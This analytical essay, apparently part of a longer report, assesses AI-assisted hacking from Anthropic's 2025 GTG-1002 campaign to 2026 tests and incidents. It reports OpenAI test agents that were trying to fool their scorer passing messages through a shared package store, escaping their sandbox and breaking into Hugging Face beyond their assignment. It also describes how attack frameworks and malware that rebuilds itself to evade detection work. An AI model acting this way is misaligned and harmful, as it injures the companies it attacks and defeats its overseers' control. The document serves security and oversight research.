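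China remains the most likely culprit, based on evidence that only Anthropic and perhaps its partners have seen. If the attribution were wrong, the campaign would be weaker evidence of China's intentions but equally strong evidence of AI's abilities, and possibly stronger. A well-funded state group can supply skilled programmers to build a framework and correct Claude's mistakes. If a small criminal gang had achieved the same results, the AI would presumably have contributed more of the skill.

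### How autonomous the operation was

Some critics doubted that the attack could have worked as Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while other users got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reprinted his remarks.

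Tentler seems to have misread the figure. The 80 to 90 percent is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it carried out successfully. Claude could do nearly all the work and still do much of it badly, which is close to what Anthropic described. In Anthropic's account, the hackers had the same trouble with Claude that Tentler did.

Murray thought the group might have got more reliable work out of Claude than most people can, but he also found the basic story unsurprising. Claude Code already helps programmers a great deal, and many of the tasks in an intrusion resemble programming. If the story is unsurprising, the report is less newsworthy but easier to believe.

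Others accepted most of Anthropic's account but denied that the operation was new. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the operation looked like advanced automation under human direction and that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University noted that state hackers have automated parts of their work for years. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* pointed to Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents run more than 150 security tools but still needs a human expert.

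This is a serious objection, and the answer depends on what the AI decided. An ordinary hacking toolkit can scan a thousand machines in minutes, but somebody has to choose what to do next or write rules in advance that cover every case. An AI agent can make that choice itself when a result is unexpected. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial but that the AI's largely self-directed coordination was alarming. Jason Healey, a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, wrote in The Strategist that most reports of AI in hacking concern narrow uses, whereas in this case the AI automated nearly the whole chain of an attack.

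Healey is right about the range of tasks. Anthropic's list of what Claude did runs from mapping networks to sorting stolen files, and no critic has offered an earlier documented case in which one AI system did so many of them in real intrusions. But the range of tasks doesn't show how much judgement Claude used. Mitrokotsa's comparison with scripting would be fair if the group's programmers had written a fixed sequence and Claude merely filled in each step, but it would leave out what made Claude useful if Claude was choosing which systems to attack and which methods to try.

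Jen Easterly gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up and which the group could have done with standard tools. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failure, which are most of the evidence needed to settle the question. Anthropic has published none of these, so its description of Claude's choices rests on its own reading of the logs.

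Part of the dispute was over how to describe the operation's autonomy. Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and in late November the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous". Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) had already said that Anthropic was describing the first fully automated cyberattack. It also asked readers to imagine Chinese spies tampering with an American water system in a few clicks, a future it called "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic's report described neither a fully automated attack nor tampering with a water system. But the company was partly responsible for the confusion, because it wrote of an attack "without substantial human intervention" when people had to approve every escalation.

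Several critics went further and argued that AI agents in general could not yet carry out long chains of tasks without human input. Controlled tests are a much better way to check that claim than arguments over one company's logs.

### What Anthropic had to gain

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, responded to the report by writing that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies already in the lead. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. In October 2025, before the report came out, the White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

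Anthropic had something to gain. Its report advises security teams to use AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. Graham told Congress that a large fraction of the world's biggest cybersecurity companies had tried or deployed its models. He also used the campaign to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China, which would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The company has also overstated its models' hacking skill before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan showed that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. The Stack, which recounted the episode, reported that Clinton then said he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The first version of the 2025 announcement also exaggerated Claude's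 speed, though Anthropic quickly corrected the error.

LeCun's specific charge fits the evidence less well. Graham asked Congress for government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat information, support for defenders and continued limits on chip exports. The chip limits would hinder Chinese companies that release open models, but none of his requests would ban such models. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since his employer had invested heavily in open models.

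The story also reflected badly on Anthropic. It had to admit that spies had used its product to break into companies and governments, and Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham at the hearing why detection had taken about two weeks. Inventing the campaign would have been riskier still, because Anthropic says it notified victims and worked with the authorities, so quite a few people could have exposed a fabrication. Graham also repeated the main claims under oath. The company's interests are a better reason to distrust how it characterized the break-ins than to doubt that they took place.

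### What anyone else has confirmed

As of early December 2026, no government, victim or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence, and no one appears to have matched GTG-1002 to a previously known hacking group.

The hearing of 17 December 2025 was the obvious occasion for the US government to do so, but all four witnesses before the two subcommittees came from private companies. Royal Hansen is a vice president who runs security engineering at Google, which has its own threat-intelligence team and its own leading AI models. He referred to "the attack described by Anthropic" and did not say that Google had seen the same group. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited Anthropic's report for his account of the campaign. When Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency have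 when hackers misuse AI tools, Graham replied that he was not familiar with the specifics.

Members of both parties nevertheless treated the campaign as established fact. Magaziner called it the first publicly known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States, and used it to criticize President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. The hearing usefully put Anthropic's reasons for blaming China on the public record, but it added no second source.

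The Congressional Research Service was more careful in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. It wrote that the attackers had "allegedly" automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign and noted that some researchers doubted how successful or autonomous the campaign was. But it also wrote that the group had targeted the code behind Claude, whereas Graham had testified that nobody compromised Claude's code or broke into Anthropic. That mistake suggests the service was relying on public accounts, without inside information from the government.

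The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the case as a real attack by a semi-autonomous system, with humans stepping in at critical decisions. It adds that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. The description is sensible, but it follows Anthropic's own.

Security organisations have repeated the story in more cautious terms. MITRE ATT&CK attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor and does not link it to any other group. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, describes a "Chinese-speaking group" and credits the findings to Anthropic. Neither organisation says that the Chinese state was responsible.

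The pages on the campaign from the security company SOCRadar and the threat database Malpedia repeat Anthropic's report with some errors and do not independently confirm it. SOCRadar wrote that global cybersecurity firms had detected the campaign and that it ran from late 2022 to mid-2025. By those dates, it began before Anthropic had released Claude to the public and ended before Anthropic noticed anything. Malpedia's *GTG-1002* entry gives the campaign's length as 18 months, which matches neither SOCRadar's dates nor Anthropic's. The entry lists no other names for the group and no associated malware, and its only two references are Anthropic and SOCRadar.

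The lack of confirmation is weaker evidence against the campaign than it may seem. Companies rarely volunteer that spies have stolen their data, since customers may leave and shareholders may sue, and intelligence agencies often keep what they know secret. Nobody in a position to know has contradicted Anthropic, even though the White House had little reason to protect a company that its own AI adviser had just accused of fear-mongering. If Anthropic had made up its dealings with the authorities, an official could easily have said so. It is therefore very likely that the campaign happened, fairly likely that a Chinese state group ran it, and much less certain that Claude was as independent as Anthropic believes.

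A victim that came forward could also help show whether the attackers used a language model. Volexity inferred that a group it was tracking used language models because its campaigns were fast and varied and some of its decisions made no sense. Volexity had high confidence in this but warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. One of GTG-1002's victims could check its logs for the same signs, such as logins that came too fast for a person or repeated attempts with passwords that never existed.

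## Controlled tests: whether AI agents could run a whole intrusion

By the time Anthropic published its report, researchers had begun testing AI agents on practice networks to see whether they could carry out long chains of hacking tasks without human help. Results from 2025 show what the hackers' models could plausibly have done, and results from 2026 show what a state could attempt now.

### Tests from around the time of the campaign

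The closest parallel to GTG-1002's framework is *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The team built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, including one inspired by the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. They counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one critical asset (a key machine or important data).

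Language models did badly when they had to write every command themselves. The best such setup, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions the researchers had written with an expert, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. The models wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, carried out relevant ones incorrectly and built up an unwieldy record of their earlier steps.

The team then put a layer of software called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model chose each broad task, such as infecting a particular server, and specialised programs carried it out. The same model's successes rose to 37 out of 40. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. Even a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of the networks.

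On ten of the networks, Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, a popular attack tool that has more than 1,000 built-in actions but no language model. It made almost no progress, which is evidence against some critics' claim that ordinary automation could have done what Claude did in the 2025 campaign. The language models also mostly failed when they had no software to carry out their plans.

But Incalmo used only publicly known flaws, and it did much worse on a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Everyone started with a student's level of access. The researchers scored about ten hours of work by the severity and technical difficulty of the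 flaws each participant found. Incalmo found nothing, because its task plan was too rigid and it stalled during early reconnaissance.

The team's own system, ARTEMIS, used a supervising model that created sub-agents as needed. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The software around the model again made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two inside Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent.

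The ARTEMIS results also give some idea of how often agents of that period reported false findings. Anthropic has never published that rate for the campaign. Two of the 11 findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were invalid, as were five of the 11 from the other version, even though ARTEMIS had a module for checking findings before it submitted them. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

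The contest measured how well the agents found and exploited flaws, which is only part of an intrusion. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions that their systems flagged, so ARTEMIS did not have to avoid detection.

### Why Anthropic's own testers were less impressed

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 with a system card, or safety report. In it, Anthropic reported that red-teamers, specialists who probe a model for dangerous abilities, had found the model unable to run mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. Anthropic had noticed the espionage campaign two weeks earlier, so the hackers had presumably used older and weaker models for the 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work that AI did.

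The two statements are compatible, partly because they describe different things. A model can do most of the work in an operation that it could not run by itself. The campaign was not advanced, since it relied on known techniques, and people chose the targets and made every decision to escalate.

The framework explains much of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long a hacking task can be, in a human expert's working time, before a model becomes unreliable at it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fairly small computing budget, would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

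Suppose an intrusion consists of ten such tasks in a row, and that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of completing all ten is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

Now suppose that the software can recognise a failure and gives the model up to three attempts at each task. The chance of completing any one task rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and the chance of completing all ten becomes:

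0.992¹⁰ ≈ 92 percent

So a model that usually fails at a whole operation can do nearly all of the work if a framework divides the job into small pieces and checks each one. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. A human who can see what went wrong can then help, and Klein described GTG-1002's operators as correcting Claude in this way.

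The tests from 2025 therefore make Anthropic's account believable. They can't confirm the autonomy share.

### The UK government's simulated networks

Models have improved a lot since then. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, was completing all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time. Each would take a human expert at least eight hours.

AISI also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can link many tasks into one attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10.

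Another range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places like factories and power stations. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That result predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which would probably do better.

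Both networks were small and undefended, and the model began each attack with access to the network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. The builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

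On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The models started without passwords and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs. The last column below uses the formula applied earlier to the campaign's success rate to show how much uncertainty so few attempts leave.

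| Month (2026) | Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
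| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GTG-1002, by contrast, had mostly used existing tools.

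Nobody approved or corrected anything during these runs. On a network like Zero Energy, the best models no longer need a person to decide when to escalate, though a spy agency might still want one for political reasons.

A mistake in the test's router configuration let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they never had to break in from outside. They still had to defeat the internal defences without a password, but the test shows much less about getting into a guarded network than about moving through one. AISI plans a corrected version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

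AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. A state might avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. No company would then have logs of the kind that exposed GTG-1002. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

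Other tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest where its limits lay. When OpenAI released the model in September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, an AI security lab, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber, which Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes as a set of real products and networks with their real defences and no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A state's launch-order systems are presumably fully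 hardened, or at least should be.

### Defenders, strange equipment and air gaps

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate alarms, lock accounts or disconnect machines. A team that noticed GPT-6.2 Astra early in a median run would have had most of a day to stop it. In remarks reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautioned that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real companies' networks, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some of these unaided.

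The limited evidence on stealth is less impressive than the evidence on breaking in. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 52 percent for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although only Astra, the newer model, could solve Zero Energy. Its greater skill at intrusion evidently did not make it much better at avoiding notice. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study that used several practice networks, found that the agents it tested could complete some realistic attacks but often set off decoys and left warning signs under pressure from defenders. Their performance was also inconsistent across repeated runs of the same test.

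AISI's early ranges imposed no penalty for triggering an alarm. This exaggerates a spy's prospects only somewhat, because a spy with thirty targets usually loses just one of them when noticed. But for a state preparing a disarming strike, one alarm could ruin the whole plan, because the rival might check its other systems, switch to backups or put its forces on alert. Repeated attempts, which greatly raised the success rate in the ten-task example, also give defenders more chances to notice.

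Reliability matters in a similar way. Suppose an attacker has the 3-in-10 success rate seen on Cooling Tower against each of several plants, and the outcomes are independent. An attacker who tries ten plants has a 97 percent chance of disabling at least one, but the chance of disabling four particular plants at the same moment is less than 1 percent. Even a model that succeeded 95 percent of the time would have only a 60 percent chance of disabling ten particular targets together. The 12 perfect runs on Zero Energy are too few to show that GPT-6.2 Astra is that reliable.

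Unfamiliar military equipment is more of a problem for a disarming strike than for espionage. Spies can learn a great deal from office computers, which run the kind of widely documented software that Zero Energy contained, but an attacker trying to block launch orders may face custom equipment with no public manual. The Astra models' experiments suggest that the models could learn an unfamiliar system by practising on a copy, but experimenting on the real one could reveal the attack. Secrecy may also hurt the defender, because fewer outsiders have examined such a system and more of its flaws may have survived.

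None of AISI's ranges tested an air gap either. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, but this only stopped the models from using outside resources. They could still send commands to the range's network and read the results, an exchange that an AI agent depends on. GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73 million tokens, or fragments of text, in a median run.

To work across an air gap, the attacker would need a hidden communication link or a model running on computers inside the rival's facility. The strongest models need specialised hardware that would be hard to smuggle in. A smaller model might fit on machines already there, but it would be less capable. Ordinary malicious software that someone carried in, even if an AI had written it, could not adapt to surprises as the models did in Zero Energy. Spies who want classified files face the same barrier, but most of them can find something else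 worth stealing on a connected network. An attacker who needs to silence an isolated command post has no alternative target.

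## Later intrusions observed in 2026: what spread and what improved

By September 2026 the 2025 campaign no longer looked unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whom the company caught using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected state groups, criminals and political activists. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Several of these attackers had not needed to write a framework, which Klein had called the hardest part of the 2025 system, because frameworks that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, do much the same job.

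Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and writes that they are not typical. They are good evidence that the method had spread beyond one Chinese group, but not of how common it had become. Anthropic may have found more cases partly because it was looking harder. Its study of 832 banned accounts drew on a broader sample but ended in March 2026.

Unlike the 2025 report, the September report includes indicators of compromise for the Russian group and most of the criminals, but lists none for the Chinese-speaking group described below. The hackers all used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, so these cases probably understate what a state could do with the best AI available.

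### Russian spies with self-repairing malware

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukraine and its supporters. The group's more than 20 targets included ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, and drone manufacturers. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking unit that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

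Anthropic gives much more detail about the results than in 2025. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it target guests connected with Ukraine.

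Knowing how a drone's vision works might help Russia defeat that drone in battle. No other hacking case Anthropic has reported comes closer to weakening an enemy's weapons, but even in this one the group only copied information.

The group's main innovation was using AI agents to evade detection. Security products recognise malicious software partly by features of known malware. Once a product recognises a program, the attacker has to write a new version, which used to take time and skilled labour. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were flagging its programs. When a program was flagged, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested it until no product flagged it.

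Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden of each round back onto defenders, though it adds "at least in theory" to its claim that attackers can now move faster than new detections. The caution is sensible because a security team may still notice a strange login or someone exporting a whole mailbox, even when attackers have rebuilt a program to hide it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the group stayed hidden in any victim's network.

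Anthropic's descriptions of the human role are a little hard to reconcile. According to the case study, people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions that drove the automated work, but according to the report's closing discussion, a human made each targeting decision. Both could be true if people chose whom to attack and left the routine work to the agents. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected victims' cloud files with nobody involved.

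In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi method, which it called CaptiveCrunch. The report supports Anthropic's claim that the break-ins happened, though Anthropic does not mention whether Microsoft also saw signs of AI. No comparable outside confirmation of the 2025 campaign has appeared.

### Zero-day research in Changsha

Anthropic places the operators of GTG-10007 in Changsha, in southern China, and identifies two of them as undergraduates in computing and communications. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic calls the work espionage and notes that some of what they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that the government ordered it. The students would fit easily into the commercial market that supplies many of China's state hackers.

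The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic names three results:

- It copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company.
- It got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.
- It obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Anthropic also writes that the group did its hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which seems to conflict with the last result. An automated workflow may have fetched those records, but Anthropic doesn't explain the apparent conflict.

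The more important work took place in the group's lab. Its agents examined software in network and security appliances, the kind of internet-facing equipment that Volt Typhoon had exploited. They proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits, tested them on copies of the product and revised them until they worked. The research continued while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A separate effort found several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders, and the group confirmed them in its lab.

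Anthropic called the dozen flaws "possible", and some may have been false findings. But the confirmed flaws are an advance on the 2025 campaign, in which Anthropic reported no zero-days. The method requires a copy of the product to practise on, which is easy to get for a commercial firewall and presumably much harder for equipment built for one country's nuclear forces.

People still built the workflows, decided how to use their output, and took part in the break-ins. The agents worked most independently on research and on gathering public material, where a mistake was unlikely to alert a victim. Thirteen of them ran on a schedule, downloading material such as contract notices from American military websites.

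### How fast and how cheap

The criminal cases in the September report give the clearest figures for speed. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a loose group known for data theft and extortion, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

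A French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and breached at least 14 of them, or 33 percent. The 2025 campaign's success rate was about 13 percent if it had four victims. In a later case, according to HuffPost Greece's account of a Reuters investigation, a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and breached over 100, or roughly 8 percent. The computing cost about $5,000, or $50 per victim.

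These rates are not strictly comparable, because entering a website is usually easier than entering the network behind it. One of the October victims, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the hacker reached only a secondary page of instruction manuals. The figures are strong evidence that attempts had become easy to launch, but only weakly suggest that a typical attempt had become more likely to succeed.

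Anthropic cannot see much of this activity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese state hackers using AI can launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that the hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheaper and refuses less often than its American rivals.

In July, attackers used agents based on open-source software against an Asian government. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that the security company Dream found the agents had compromised 85 accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. Lagonsin writes that the agents then moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes this step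 as scanning those organisations for weaknesses, a much smaller achievement than getting in. Even if the agents did get in, nuclear safety agencies normally regulate civilian reactors and have no role in launching missiles.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most independent intrusion of 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

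Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces it to tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that all the test computers shared a store of software packages and began leaving each other messages in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

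Most of the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and they divided up the job. One agent sent around a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent. The agents adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid damaging one another's work. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the rest.

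The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find clues about the scorer there. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning it found a way to make the company's servers reveal data they were not meant to reveal. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon one was running its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents eventually took part.

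OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also exploited previously unknown flaws, including one in the package store that let them reach the internet.

No human approved an escalation, corrected a mistake or even knew the attack was under way. The attack is therefore much better evidence than the 2025 campaign that AI agents can run a whole intrusion against a real company. It also suggests that a large group of agents can divide up a long project and exploit one member's discovery within hours. METR judged that agents of similar ability working alone probably could not have achieved some of the group's results, even if they ran for a long time.

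The coordination had serious flaws, though. Agents got into conflicts, and some crashed their own machines. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they did not simply submit them. Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. METR could not tell how much the agents' cooperation had helped them and how much it had distracted them.

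The most important difference in a state campaign is that somebody wants a particular result from a particular victim. GTG-1002's operators chose their targets and could call off an attack. OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody at OpenAI wanted them to touch, and by METR's account they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. A government could not plan around agents like these, because it would need them to attack the systems it chose, wait for its order and stop when told. The incident is evidence that capable agents may not do any of this reliably.

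The agents also had advantages that few attackers have, including an unreleased model and OpenAI's computing resources. They made little effort to hide from Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with public models or data. They also took less than a spy would have. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which the only customer content they accessed was five data sets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym.

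Commentators disagree over whether the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) reject the phrase in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex routes through computer systems, and that the failure lay with the people who removed safeguards without properly isolating the test. They are right about the isolation. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. But METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were following instructions.

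The evidence for this incident is far better than for the 2025 campaign, because the attacker's records, the victim's account and an outside investigation by METR all support the main facts. However, METR's investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what is noted in the text.

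It was not an isolated accident. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) note in *BlueSTAR* that Anthropic reported three similar incidents within days. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 test attempts in late July. None of those actions succeeded.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| | 2025 campaign | GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 | Hugging Face break-in |
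|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Chose targets and approved each escalation | Chose targets and refined workflows; some jobs ran unattended | Set the test tasks; no part in the attack |
| False findings | Slowed the operators | No rate published | A shared false assumption drove the attack |
| Unknown flaws | None reported | Several, confirmed in GTG-10007's lab | Several, used in the attack |
| Stealth | Anthropic noticed within two weeks | GTG-20006's agents rebuilt detected malware | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
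| Targets | Companies and government agencies | Governments, drone makers and other companies | An AI company |
| Damage | Stolen data | Stolen data | Stolen code, credentials and limited data |

The largest change is that agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial products and live systems, during GTG-10007's research and the break-in at Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI makes existing gaps easier to exploit but does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound. That was a fair description of the 2025 campaign, but these later cases make it harder to defend. Even so, the agents' way into Hugging Face began with passwords that people had left on the public internet.

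Boboila and colleagues claim that neither the 2025 campaign nor the Hugging Face break-in required a skilled human operator. This is right about Hugging Face but doubtful about 2025, when people built the framework and corrected Claude's errors. Humans clearly did less of the routine work in 2026, but Anthropic says they still made the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to profit from it. It also says that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. More autonomy made attacks cheaper and faster, but not necessarily more harmful.

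It's unclear whether false findings became rarer, because Anthropic still hasn't published how often they occur. Some attackers got better at catching them. GTG-10007 told its agents to provide evidence and tested its exploits on real products, while a Russian-speaking criminal's system retried each reported way in before recording it. Such checks work when a computer can test the claim. They would not have caught the mistake about the scorer, which the agents never tested by submitting an answer.

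Stealth probably improved least, apart from GTG-20006's rebuilt malware. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's NCSC found in March 2026 that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. OpenAI's agents were noisy enough to knock out the company's package store on 4 July, a week before they entered Hugging Face. They escaped containment because people misjudged the warnings, and staff at a nuclear command centre might not make the same mistake.

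### Has an AI-run operation disabled anything?

That outage at OpenAI is one of the few documented cases in which AI agents stopped a real system from working. It was accidental and affected an internal software service. As of early December 2026, no public account appears to describe an AI-run operation that physically or militarily disabled its target.

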